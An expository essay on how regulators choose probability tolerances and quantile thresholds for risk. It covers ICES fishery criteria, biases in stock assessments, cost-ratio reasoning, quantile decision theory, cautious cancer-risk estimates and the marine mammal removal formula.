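ICES usually judges a fishing plan to be precautionary if the spawning stock has no more than a 5% probability of being below its limit biomass. Before 2013, the scientists who evaluated plans calculated this probability in three ways. Most averaged the yearly probabilities over the simulated period. Others used the highest probability in any single year, or the probability that the stock would fall below the limit at least once.

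The 2013 workshop illustrated the difference with a simulated plan in which the yearly chance of being below the floor rises to 22% in years 3 and 4, then falls to nearly zero after year 10.

| Reading | Years 1–20 | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the yearly chances | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Highest yearly chance | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one year below the floor | 42% | 40% | 2% |

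If the evaluator averages, the plan passes over 20 years but fails over ten. If the evaluator ignores the first decade, the plan passes under every interpretation. Scientists evaluating a plan for Rockall haddock in 2012 left out the first ten years. Doing this shows how a plan performs once the effect of the starting stock has worn off, but it excludes the early risk to the stock that people are about to fish.

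The workshop recommended using the highest yearly chance that a stock falls below its floor. This catches a dangerous early period that an average would hide, and it resembles the advice ICES already gave each year for stocks without a long-term plan. The participants accepted that a stock would sometimes fall below its floor under this definition, and did not consider that catastrophic. For stocks where this is likely, they also wanted evidence of recovery. To provide it, the analyst cuts the supply of young fish in the simulation until the stock sinks to the floor, then checks that the plan brings it back without further intervention.

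ICES's *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary* applies one criterion to medium- and long-lived species in all plans evaluated from 2013, and a similar one to short-lived species. Advice from ICES (2019) again defines the risk as the highest probability of falling below the floor in any year of a set period. Short-lived species need separate treatment because some fall below the floor more than 5% of the time even without fishing. The workshop provisionally suggested that fishing should at most double this natural probability. The "5% rule" would then allow a 40% probability for a stock that would be below its floor in 20% of years without fishing.

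The 5% figure also has legal force. The European Union's 2016 plan for Baltic cod, herring and sprat requires catch limits that leave less than a 5% probability of a stock falling below its limit biomass. Stockholm University's *Comment on ICES' advice* (2025) reports that compliance would have meant cutting the next year's catch of herring in the Gulf of Bothnia by 62%. The wording of the criterion and the width of the forecast therefore matter a great deal to the fleet.

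### Why one assessment understates its own uncertainty

Scientists can't count every fish in the sea, so they estimate biomass by fitting a model to catches, surveys and the ages of sampled fish. The fit also gives a margin of error for the estimate, but that margin does not include any error in the model's structure or fixed inputs.

Ralston and colleagues compared it with how much assessments of the same stock disagree. Their most striking case was Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied and most valuable stocks on the West Coast. Scientists had assessed it 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Between assessments, analysts change the model's structure, its fixed inputs, the data and the software, and the review panel changes too.

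To measure this disagreement, they collected 81 full assessments of 17 data-rich stocks. For each stock and year, they took the logarithm of every biomass estimate and calculated how far it was from the average. They used at most the last 20 years of each record, so the 1985 whiting estimates did not inflate the result. The pooled standard deviation was 0.36, equivalent to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 37%. The coefficients reported in the latest assessments for their own estimates averaged 18%.

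The disagreement between assessments was the larger figure for 13 of the 17 stocks. A small margin can be misleading, as it was for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish. Its latest assessment had a coefficient of 9%, tied for the lowest, but its three assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock, with a log standard deviation of 0.92. Most of the change came in 2005, when new information altered an assumption about which sizes of fish the gear catches.

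An assessment can also look more certain because scientists know less. When data are too thin to estimate an input such as the natural death rate, the analyst fixes it at a plausible value, and the model treats that value as known. Suppose sampling error contributes a log standard deviation of 0.15 to the biomass estimate, and doubt about the natural death rate contributes an independent 0.30. An analyst with enough data to include both sources reports 0.34. An analyst who has to fix the death rate reports at most the sampling error, which is below 0.34 unless thin data have more than doubled it. Ralston and colleagues note that the stated uncertainty is therefore often greater for stocks that scientists know better. A quantile threshold that used these figures directly would allow a larger catch because scientists knew less about the stock.

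The Pacific council adopted an uncertainty value of 0.36 for its data-rich stocks, and doubled or quadrupled it for stocks with less information. These multipliers were judgements, based on a consensus that less data cannot mean less uncertainty. Even the 0.36 is a lower bound, because it covers only error in the current biomass. It treats the best fishing rate as known exactly, and leaves out forecasting error and the effects of climate. Successive assessments also share most of their data, so their estimates can be similar and still be wrong.

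A catch limit applies to future years, so the calculation should include forecasting error. West Coast researchers have since developed a method that calculates the uncertainty directly from projections of biomass and the overfishing limit. This brings the estimate of σ closer to the quantity the rule uses, because two assessments with the same estimate of today's stock may still produce different catch forecasts.

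### Errors that lean one way

Widening a distribution helps if errors are as likely to be high as low. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, looked for errors that tended to be in one direction. They compared 756 older biomass estimates from 230 stocks with the latest assessment's estimate for the same stock and year. They expected the later estimates to be more accurate on average because they use more years of data.

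The older assessments overestimated biomass, relative to the stock's historical maximum, by 11.5% on average. The old figure was more than 1.5 times the new one in 17% of assessments, and more than double in 8.5%. The estimate for a given year changed by a factor of 1.40 on average from one assessment to the next.

The overestimates were largest for depleted stocks, where they do the most damage. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates of the state of collapsed stocks were roughly double those from the latest models, while estimates for healthy stocks were too low. The final year of an assessment was usually the most inflated, so a flat trend could look like a rising one. Edgar and colleagues call these false rises "phantom recoveries". A manager who saw one would think that the stock was larger than it was and that existing rules were working. The researchers found no sign that the bias had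 shrunk in more recent assessments.

Part of the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks may be an artefact, because Edgar and colleagues used the latest assessment to class stocks as overfished. A stock whose latest estimate is too low is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will then look too high. Classing stocks by their status five years earlier gave similar results, but this removes the problem only if the earlier status doesn't come from the same assessment. The 11.5% average avoids the problem because it covers all the stocks, though it still relies on the latest assessment being closer to the truth.

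In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary on the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) blame models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is, and modellers who fill in unknown inputs with values that have worked before, which pulls results towards what they expect. Froese and Pauly overstate one finding, however. Edgar and colleagues estimated that correcting for bias would raise the number of stocks below a fifth of their maximum from 41 to 53, an increase of 29%. Froese and Pauly instead claim that 29% of the stocks the FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished.

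Froese and Pauly advise using the lower confidence limit of an estimate, instead of the mean or median, when there is strong doubt about the model. This amounts to choosing a low quantile, and how much it protects depends on the width of the interval. If σ is 0.18, roughly the value reported in the Pacific assessments, the bottom of a 95% interval is 30% below the central estimate. The true value should fall below that only 2.5% of the time. But in 17% of the comparisons by Edgar and colleagues, the later figure was at least a third below the original. If σ is 0.36, the bottom of the interval is about half the central estimate, and the later figure was below that in roughly 8% of comparisons. Some of these misses reflect errors in the later assessments. Even so, Froese and Pauly's other recommendation, that agencies remove known bias from the estimates, looks more urgent than the choice of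 confidence limit.

### How a wrong distribution defeats the tolerance

The catch formula for a lognormal overfishing limit makes it possible to compare these errors with a change in P*. Suppose scientists use a standard deviation of σ when the true value is s, and their median is k times the true median. The actual chance of overfishing is then

Φ((zσ + ln k) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and z is the quantile matching the intended P*. The results for a stated σ of 0.36 are:

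| Intended P* | True σ is 0.72 | Median is 11.5% too high | Median is 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 47% | 57% | 84% |
| 40% | 45% | 52% | 81% |
| 25% | 37% | 35% | 67% |
| 10% | 26% | 16% | 44% |

A council that tightens its P* from 40% to 10% cuts its catch by almost a third. But if the median is 50% too high, the actual chance of overfishing under the tighter rule is still 44%, more than the 40% the council accepted before. At a P* of 45%, even the average bias that Edgar and colleagues found would raise the chance of overfishing above the 50% that the court in *Daley* allowed.

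Understating σ by half does little harm at a tolerance near 50% but a great deal at a strict one, where an intended 1% risk becomes 12%. A council in this position would get more protection from correcting σ than from lowering P*. At a P* of 10%, replacing a σ of 0.36 with the correct 0.72 would cut the catch by 37%, whereas lowering P* from 25% to 10% without correcting σ would cut it by only 20%.

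### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can start with a hindcast, which means removing the most recent years of data, refitting the model and predicting the removed data. Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues, in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence*, recommend predicting something people observe, such as the catch per unit of fishing effort, because biomass is always an estimate. They divide the model's average error by that of a naive forecast, so a score above 1 means the model did worse than the naive forecast. Their second test checks whether estimates of the stock drift steadily up or down as the analyst removes years of data. They prefer to rely on prediction because an analyst can make a model look stable by having it ignore the data, or make it fit well by adding parameters.

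A test of this approach on albacore tuna in the Indian Ocean used 1,440 versions of the assessment, each with a different combination of values for seven uncertain inputs. The version that the region's tuna commission considered most plausible gave closely clustered estimates, most of which suggested sustainable fishing. Estimates from the full set varied much more and tended to suggest an overfished stock. The commission's preferred version also failed the drift test, and the versions that passed tended to show overfishing.

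When models disagree by more than any one model's margin of error, Kell and colleagues would base the advice on several models, weighted by how well they pass such tests. They want everyone to agree on the tests beforehand, because otherwise a party that wants a higher or lower catch can pick the models that support it. The share of models showing overfishing depends on how many values of each input the analysts decided to try, so it is not a probability of overfishing.

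Coverage is simpler to check. The reviewer collects past forecasts and counts how often the later value fell inside the stated interval, or beyond the chosen quantile. A short record can expose gross overconfidence but is of little use for testing strict tolerances. Of 20 forecasts of a 95th percentile, one should be exceeded on average. If the true rate were 10%, the reviewer would still have a 39% chance of seeing no more than one exceedance. To show with 95% confidence that a 1% tolerance holds, a reviewer would need about 300 independent forecasts without a breach. Few fisheries have records that long, and past forecasts for a single stock are not independent.

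Simulated probabilities have sampling error. ICES calculates that if the true risk is 5%, a simulation with 100 runs will typically give an estimate between 1% and 9%, while 1,000 runs narrow the range to between 4% and 6%. One evaluation of haddock in 2010 used 50 runs, so each run changed the estimate by two percentage points. Estimating the highest yearly risk takes even more runs, because the year with the highest estimate is often the one with the most unlucky draws. The 2013 workshop created a summary template so that scientists would record such details with every evaluation. Bertignac, Bjornsson and colleagues (2019), in *Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE2)*, had to ask for the templates again, and scientists filled in almost all of them only then.

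Expert judgement needs the same scrutiny as a model. The Pacific council asks its assessors to give their main scenario a probability of 50% and to set a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario on either side of it, with a probability of 25% each. In a preliminary look at nine assessments, Ralston and colleagues found that only three of the ranges were wider than the 37% variation they had measured between assessments. Some assessors had not stated the probabilities.

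A reviewer can test experts by asking them for 90% intervals on related quantities whose values are already recorded or will soon be known. A well-calibrated expert should miss about one in ten, and on a set of ten questions would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The test questions need to resemble the real one, because an expert who is good at predicting next year's survey may be badly overconfident about the chance of a collapse.

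## Choosing the quantile from the costs of error

Even with a well-tested distribution, a manager still has to choose which quantile to compare with the limit. If an error costs a fixed amount per unit in each direction, those costs determine which quantile to use, and no other rule has a lower expected cost. In a yes-or-no decision about a possible catastrophe, the average probability matters instead, and using a high percentile can direct effort to the smaller danger.

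### Balancing two kinds of error

Suppose a manager has to choose an activity level x, such as a catch, without knowing the safe level S. Each unit of x above S costs c_over. Each unit by which x falls short of S costs c_under, because the manager gave up activity that would have been safe. The expected cost is

c_over × E[max(x − S, 0)] + c_under × E[max(S − x, 0)]

Now imagine raising x by one small unit. If the level was already too high, which has probability P(S < x), the extra unit adds c_over. If the level was too low, it saves c_under. The manager should keep raising x until the expected loss from one more unit equals the expected saving:

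c_over × P(S < x) = c_under × P(S > x)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at the best level

P(S < x) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

The left side is P*, the chance of overshooting. The best x is therefore the P* quantile of S's distribution, whatever its shape.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing the demand. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) gives the standard result that if an item costs c to make and sells for p, the most profitable stock is the (p − c)/p quantile of demand. With a cost of 1 and a price of 4, the seller loses 1 on each unsold item and forgoes a profit of 3 on each missed sale, so the seller should stock up to the 75th percentile.

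Someone buying protection faces the same problem. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) models a buyer for whom protection costs C per unit and each unit of unprotected loss costs L. The buyer should add protection until the chance that losses exceed it falls to C/L. An electricity grid operator who pays $10 for each unit of reserve and loses $200 for each unit of shortage should hold enough reserve to cover the 95th percentile of the shortfall.

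### The costs behind a chosen tolerance

By the same formula, a manager who picks P* is acting as if overshooting by one unit costs (1 − P*)/P* times as much as undershooting by one.

| P* | Implied cost ratio, over to under |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 |

Under the Mid-Atlantic council's schedule, the implied ratio is 1.2 to 1 for a stock at its target and 4 to 1 for a stock at half its target. A higher ratio for the smaller stock is reasonable, because an extra tonne of overfishing does more damage to a small stock. The 50% ceiling from *Daley* amounts to presuming that overfishing is at least as bad per tonne as fishing too little.

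A ratio of 1.2 to 1 still looks low for a healthy stock. Fish left in the sea can breed, and boats may catch some of them later, so undershooting by a tonne costs less than the profit on a tonne. If later catches recover half that profit, a P* of 0.45 implies that overfishing by a tonne has a net cost of only about 60% of the profit on a tonne. A council that believes the true cost is higher should choose a lower P*.

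Economists have used the same reasoning to infer forecasters' costs from their past errors. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions* finds that the Federal Reserve treats overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as costly as underpredicting it, and that a PC manufacturer treats forecasts that are too low as about four times as costly as those that are too high. These ratios correspond to forecasting the 40th and 80th percentiles, respectively. The inference assumes that the errors reflect costs, but a pessimistic forecaster would make the same errors. A council's P* may likewise reflect habit or bargaining more than any view about costs.

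A manager who can estimate the ratio to within a factor of two or three loses fairly little by not knowing it exactly. Suppose the true ratio is 9 to 1 and the safe level follows a bell curve. The best P* is then 0.10, but choosing 0.05 raises the expected cost by only 6%, 0.25 raises it by 23%, and 0.45 doubles it.

Users of a forecast may face different losses from the same error, which is a reason for scientists to publish the whole distribution. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the full distribution as the forecast and any single number taken from it as a decision that depends on the user's losses.

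### When damage accelerates

The formula assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. Gneiting (2011) reviews proofs that a quantile is the best single forecast only for costs of this kind, although the error may be measured on another scale, such as the logarithm of the catch. Many harms grow faster than the error. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) extends the newsvendor problem to costs that become more severe as the error grows.

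Suppose the best estimate of the safe level is 100. Each unit of undershoot costs 1, but an overshoot of g units costs g²/4. An overshoot of 4 then costs the same as an undershoot of 4, while an overshoot of 20 costs five times as much as an undershoot of 20. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the best choices are:

| Standard deviation of the safe level | Best activity level | Best chance of overshooting |
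|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 37% |
| 10 | 93 | 25% |
| 20 | 80 | 16% |

With a fixed P*, the activity level already falls as uncertainty grows. If damage accelerates with the size of the overshoot, the manager should also reduce P* as uncertainty grows, because large overshoots become more likely. The Mid-Atlantic schedule changes P* with the size of the stock but not with the uncertainty, so when damage accelerates, it is too permissive for poorly understood stocks relative to well-understood ones.

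### A single catastrophe

Some decisions have no adjustable level. Suppose officials must approve or reject a project. Approval brings a benefit of 10 units but could cause a catastrophe that does 5,000 units of harm. The analysts believe there is a 10% chance that the project is dangerous, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Otherwise it is zero. Their distribution for the probability of catastrophe has a mean of 0.1%, a median of 0 and a 95th percentile of 1%.

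Expected utility is the standard criterion for such decisions. It assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility, and averages these numbers using the outcomes' probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is q, the expected utility of approval is

(1 − q) × utility without catastrophe + q × utility with catastrophe

This is linear in q, so averaging over the uncertainty about q gives the same result as using its mean. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the officials should treat the project like one with a known risk of that size. If the units measure utility, approval is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Using the 95th percentile instead would give 10 − 50 = −40, and the officials would reject a project worth approving. Risk aversion can make the catastrophe count for more than 5,000, but it doesn't change the probability.

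Using the percentile can also lead to too little caution. Suppose the chance that the project is dangerous falls from 10% to 4%, but a dangerous project would now have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe rises twentyfold, to 2%, but the 95th percentile falls to zero.

This problem comes from taking a percentile of a *probability*, and applying the quantile threshold to the harm itself avoids it. If only a catastrophe can push harm above the limit L, then P(H > L) is the mean probability of catastrophe, one in a thousand, which officials can compare with their risk tolerance. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with showing that ranking actions by their chance of exceeding a fixed level is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which all outcomes on the same side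 of the level count as equally good.

### Preferring a quantile for its own sake

A defender of percentiles could reject expected utility. Manski proposed that a rational person might instead rank actions by a fixed quantile of utility, the τ-quantile (he wrote α for τ). With τ at 0.05, the person judges each action by an outcome near the bottom of its range. When only harm matters, the person chooses the action with the lowest 95th percentile of harm. Setting τ to 0 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 1 ranks actions by their best case.

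Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, identified the assumptions behind such preferences. There are five axioms:

- **Ordering.** The person can rank all the available actions consistently.
- **Pivotal monotonicity.** Each action has a pivotal event, and the outcome in that event settles how the person ranks the action. The other outcomes can change without affecting the ranking, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it.
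- **Comparative probability.** If the person would rather win a prize when event E happens than when event F happens, changing what they get when neither happens cannot strictly reverse that preference.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person strictly prefers at least one action to another.
- **Event continuity.** It is possible to divide the future into pieces so small that adding one of them to an event does not overturn a strict preference.

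Rostek proved that people satisfy these axioms if and only if they behave as if they were maximizing one particular quantile. The second axiom is the distinctive one, and Rostek describes the behaviour behind it as picking a typical outcome and discarding the tails.

A shorter set of axioms appears in de Castro and Galvao's 2018 working paper on quantile preferences over time. Besides a consistent ranking, continuity and a preference for actions with better outcomes in every state, they assume ordinality: changing the scale of the outcomes while keeping their order leaves the ranking unchanged. Quantiles have this property because, for any continuous increasing function g,

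quantile of g(X) = g(quantile of X)

Ranking actions by a quantile of harm gives the same order whether an analyst measures harm in deaths or in the logarithm of deaths. With the mean, the choice of scale can change which action looks better. Quantiles also work for outcomes that have an order but no natural units, such as severity grades, for which a mean would depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to each grade.

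But a rule that doesn't depend on the scale of outcomes also doesn't depend on how bad the tail beyond the quantile is. If two actions have a 95th percentile of harm of 30, a person following the rule is indifferent between them, even if the worst outcomes reach 40 for one and 40,000 for the other. Manski found this "disagreeable" and suggested breaking ties with a second quantile, but that helps only with exact ties. A person following the rule would still choose an action with a 95th percentile of 29.9 and a ruinous tail over one with a 95th percentile of 30 and a mild tail.

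Maximizing a quantile can lead to strange choices about insurance. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, observe that many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire. Someone who maximizes the 0.05 quantile of wealth would pay nothing, because a fire is too unlikely to affect that quantile. If the chance of fire rose to 6%, the same person would pay any premium below $100,000.

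Quantiles are also awkward to calculate in stages. An overall average equals the probability-weighted average of the averages in each scenario, but De Castro and Galvao (2019) note in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* that quantiles don't obey this law of iterated expectations. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. Two each have a 40% chance of a harm of 100 and otherwise no harm, and the third is certain to have a harm of 100. The medians are 0, 0 and 100, so the median of the medians is 0. Yet the overall chance of harm is 60%, so the overall median is 100. De Castro and Galvao show that a person can still plan consistently by applying the quantile afresh at each date, but the result generally differs from the quantile of the overall distribution.

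The theory gives regulators limited support. It describes someone who judges everything about an action, including its benefits, by a single quantile, whereas a fishery council looks for the largest catch that passes a quantile test. Rostek similarly notes that banks usually apply value at risk, a quantile of possible losses, as a constraint while trying to maximize the average return. Her axioms therefore don't justify this kind of rule, and she advises against quantile maximization where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

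### How cautious estimates misdirect effort

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that US agencies could make the public less safe by regulating cancer risks using a "plausible upper bound", an estimate that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed. Officials could still compare risks correctly if every estimate were too high by the same factor, but in practice the exaggeration is greatest where scientists know least. Suppose hazard A is twice as dangerous as hazard B, but assessors overstate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials will concentrate on the smaller risk.

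They illustrate the error with two chemicals. Chemical A has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 and is otherwise harmless. B may seem the more frightening, but its mean risk is only half that of A. To turn this into a test of the 95th percentile, B's chance of being harmful has to be slightly above 5%. With a chance of 6% and a million people exposed to each chemical, the figures are:

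| | Mean cancers per year | 95th percentile of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | 100 | 100 |
| Chemical B | 60 | 1,000 |

If officials can remove only one chemical, the 95th percentile points to B, and the mean points to A. Removing B instead of A means 40 more cancers a year on average. At Nichols and Zeckhauser's original figure of 5%, B's 95th percentile is zero and the ranking flips back, although B's mean falls only from 60 to 50. (Their own pesticide version gives 10 cancers for A and 100 for a harmful B. These are a tenth of what the stated risks imply, but the comparison is unaffected.)

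The harm is greater when one product replaces another. If two pesticides are substitutes, banning the one with the more exaggerated risk increases the use of the other. A new product also tends to face a stricter test than the older one it would replace, because assessors must guess how people will use it and may never assess the old one.

A similar problem arose when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline in 1985. Critics warned that removing lead would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher. Its estimate for lead covered only effects seen at or near current exposures, and for heart disease it counted only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing these estimates could have blocked a rule that might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Even the cautious estimate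 for benzene from service stations was below four cases a year, however, and further analysis suggested that the lead rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to assign a probability to each plausible estimate of a risk and officials to use the average weighted by those probabilities. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. They concede that for many chemicals these probabilities would have to come from experts' subjective judgement. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, officials can place a higher value on preventing it without overstating its probability.

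Their argument is weaker when many deaths would occur together. Some people think society's loss grows with the square of the number killed in one event. On that view, A's 100 deaths count as about 10,000, while B's 6% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 6% of 1,000,000, or 60,000. B is then the greater danger, as it is at the 95th percentile. Nichols and Zeckhauser are sceptical of this view because it would make a million separate deaths no worse than one accident that kills a thousand people. They also point out that cancers from pollution are scattered among many other cases. That second point doesn't apply to a single disaster, but anyone who cares more about large disasters can still count the extra loss directly and then take the average.

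### Unknown probabilities and the value of waiting

The weighted average requires a probability that B is harmful, and experts may have little basis for estimating one. Many people are ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model in which a person considers several plausible distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Suppose the chance that B is harmful could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Its mean toll is then between 20 and 150 cancers a year, and an ambiguity-averse official would remove B before A.

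This is a coherent reason for caution, but it doesn't justify using the 95th percentile. The official would compare A's toll with 150, the worst plausible average, rather than 1,000. If A caused 200 cancers a year, the official would remove A. Using the 95th percentile, the official would remove B instead, whether the chance was 6% or 15%.

The risks of the alternatives can also be ambiguous. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because inaction creates risks too. A regulator who applies pessimistic estimates only to new products favours the status quo. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves, compared with the harm from withholding useful ones, partly because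 it wants to avoid blame.

The prospect of learning more is a better reason to look beyond the mean. In the example of the project with a 10% chance of being dangerous, approving it now is worth 5. Suppose a year of research would show whether it is dangerous. Officials could then approve the project only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the value lost by waiting a year. If that loss is less than 4, they should wait. If another project has the same mean risk but its risk is *known* to be one in a thousand, the research would reveal nothing and they should approve it immediately.

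Officials can calculate the value of waiting directly, and a percentile is a poor substitute. The value is the chance that the project is dangerous multiplied by the loss that rejecting it would avoid, here 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the chance were 4%, waiting would still be worth 1.6, but the 95th percentile of the catastrophe probability would be zero, so officials relying on it would see no reason to delay.

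Waiting also helps only if the information would arrive even without approval. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that people often learn about a drug's risks only after it reaches the market. In such cases, officials may learn more from a small, reversible release than from a longer delay. If even a small release could do irreversible damage, the calculation should include that possible loss from the start.

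### Optimistic estimates

Another argument for high percentiles is that the original estimates of harm are usually too low. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) cites substantial evidence that people making economic decisions underestimate the chance of bad outcomes and overestimate the chance of good ones. Fishery assessments have tended to overestimate fish numbers, which also makes predicted harm too low. On this view, a high percentile corrects the estimate.

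However, the size of this correction depends on the stated uncertainty, so the most overconfident analyst gets the smallest correction. Using a lower confidence limit for fish stocks has the same weakness. Where there is a record of past estimates, removing the measured bias works better.

Risk estimates may also be too high. In the late 1970s, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the EPA made benzene from one type of chemical plant a priority because of emission estimates about five times its final ones. People disputed for years whether such cases were typical. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration challenged the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. Without a record of how accurate a given type of estimate has been, choosing a high percentile to offset bias means guessing both the direction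 and the size of the bias.

### Rules that others can check

The strongest practical argument for a quantile threshold is that outsiders can audit it. The regulator publishes the limit and the tolerance in advance, and anyone can check whether a proposal passes. Maximizing expected utility requires figures for the value of a life, a species or a fishing town, and officials could adjust these to get the result they want. The cost-ratio formula can also help, because a council can debate the ratio openly, fix P*, and then apply the same rule every year.

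An auditor can also use outcomes to check coverage, as with the fishery forecasts, and *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) recommends such a check for demand forecasts. Forecasts of the mean can be compared with outcomes too, but if a few extreme events account for most of the harm, the average over a short record will be unreliable.

This advantage disappears for catastrophes. Nobody can observe the probability that a project would cause a catastrophe, only whether it does, so the outcome can't show whether the probability was above or below its stated 95th percentile. A regulator who makes many such decisions can at least check the mean probabilities, since about one in a hundred projects with a mean probability of 1% should cause a catastrophe. For a one-off decision, auditors have to examine the evidence and the method behind the estimate.

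Using a quantile across experts also makes it harder for one person to move the result. Rostek gives the example of a planner who asks citizens how dense a highway network they want. If the planner builds the average of their answers, almost everyone has a reason to exaggerate, but if the planner builds the median, nobody gains by lying. In a panel of ten experts, one member who raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 50% moves the average by about five percentage points but may not move the median. That protects the panel from exaggeration, but a member who has found a real fault can't change the result without persuading others.

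## Choosing the quantile by simulating the rule

A manager who can't credibly estimate the costs of error can choose the quantile by its long-run results instead. Analysts simulate decades of management under several candidate quantiles and look for one that meets a stated objective, such as a 95% chance that a stock ends above a set minimum. Simulation also accounts for feedback, which the cost formula ignores. This year's catch changes next year's stock, and later surveys correct some of the errors in earlier ones.

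### How the test works

Fisheries scientists call this method management strategy evaluation. Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules*, used it to compare catch rules for the Mid-Atlantic council. To choose a quantile this way:

1. Managers state the objective in numbers, with a level, a probability and a period.
2. The analyst builds a model of a stock to stand for the truth, and decides how fast it grows, how much the supply of young fish varies and how heavily fleets have fished it.
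3. The model generates the data that scientists would have, such as catches and surveys, with realistic errors.
4. A simulated assessment estimates the stock from those data alone, and the rule under test turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. The analyst removes that catch from the true stock, moves forward in time and returns to step 3.
6. After several decades the analyst records how the stock and the fishery fared, then repeats the whole history hundreds or thousands of times.
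7. The analyst tries other quantiles and other versions of the truth, including some with biased data, and looks for the quantile that meets the objective with the least loss of catch.

Shertzer and colleagues' method starts from one finished assessment and projects the stock forward. Here the analyst simulates the assessments too, and so can test how a rule performs when an assessment is wrong.

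### The 20th percentile for marine mammals

The clearest example comes from the US limit on how many marine mammals fishing boats may kill by accident. Congress wrote the formula into law in 1994:

potential biological removal = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is a minimum estimate of the population. R_max is the population's maximum yearly growth rate, by default 4% for whales and dolphins and 12% for seals and sea lions. F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. The law requires N_min to give "reasonable assurance" that the population is at least that large, but it doesn't specify a percentile. Participants at a workshop in La Jolla, California, used simulations to choose one in June 1994, according to the guidelines in *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*.

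*Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994* (Wade, 1994), a preliminary report, describes such simulations. The law's target is a population between its most productive size and its carrying capacity, the number of animals the environment can support. In Wade's model, the most productive size was 60% of carrying capacity. He required that 95% of simulated populations be above this level after 100 years, and that 95% of those that started at this level be above it after 20 years.

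Each simulated population had a carrying capacity of 10,000 and started at 30% or 60% of it. A survey every four years produced an estimate with a coefficient of variation of 0.2 or 0.8. The formula turned that estimate into a limit, and the number of animals the simulated fishery killed each year varied randomly around that limit. Wade ran 1,000 histories for each combination of starting size, growth rate and survey quality, with the recovery factor at 1.

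With precise surveys, even the 50th percentile met the 100-year condition. With imprecise surveys, meeting it required the 40th percentile or lower for whales and the 20th for seals. Wade proposed using the 20th percentile for all of them because it was the value required in the hardest case. An earlier proposal had used the 2.5th percentile. For an estimate of 10,000 animals with a coefficient of variation of 0.8, moving from the 2.5th to the 20th percentile raises N_min from about 2,500 to 5,500 and more than doubles the permitted deaths.

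The median could pass because the formula contains another margin. In Wade's model, a population at 60% of carrying capacity can replace yearly losses of about 70% of R_max, but the formula allows losses of at most half of R_max. With a perfect survey and a recovery factor of 1, the population would settle at about 74% of carrying capacity.

The tolerance for harm is therefore the 5% in Wade's criteria. The 20th percentile means that there is about a 20% chance that the population is smaller than N_min, not that the government accepts a 20% chance of depletion.

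A low percentile protects against imprecise surveys but not against biased ones, so Wade used the recovery factor to guard against bias. He reran the simulations with true deaths at twice the estimate, then with the population or its growth rate overestimated by a factor of two, with understated errors, and with surveys only every eight years. With a recovery factor of 0.65 for whales and 0.50 for seals, about 95% of populations reached the target in these trials. The final analysis, published in 1998, used 0.5 for both groups. For endangered species, Wade proposed 0.15, which kept the delay to recovery within 10% in at least 95% of runs.

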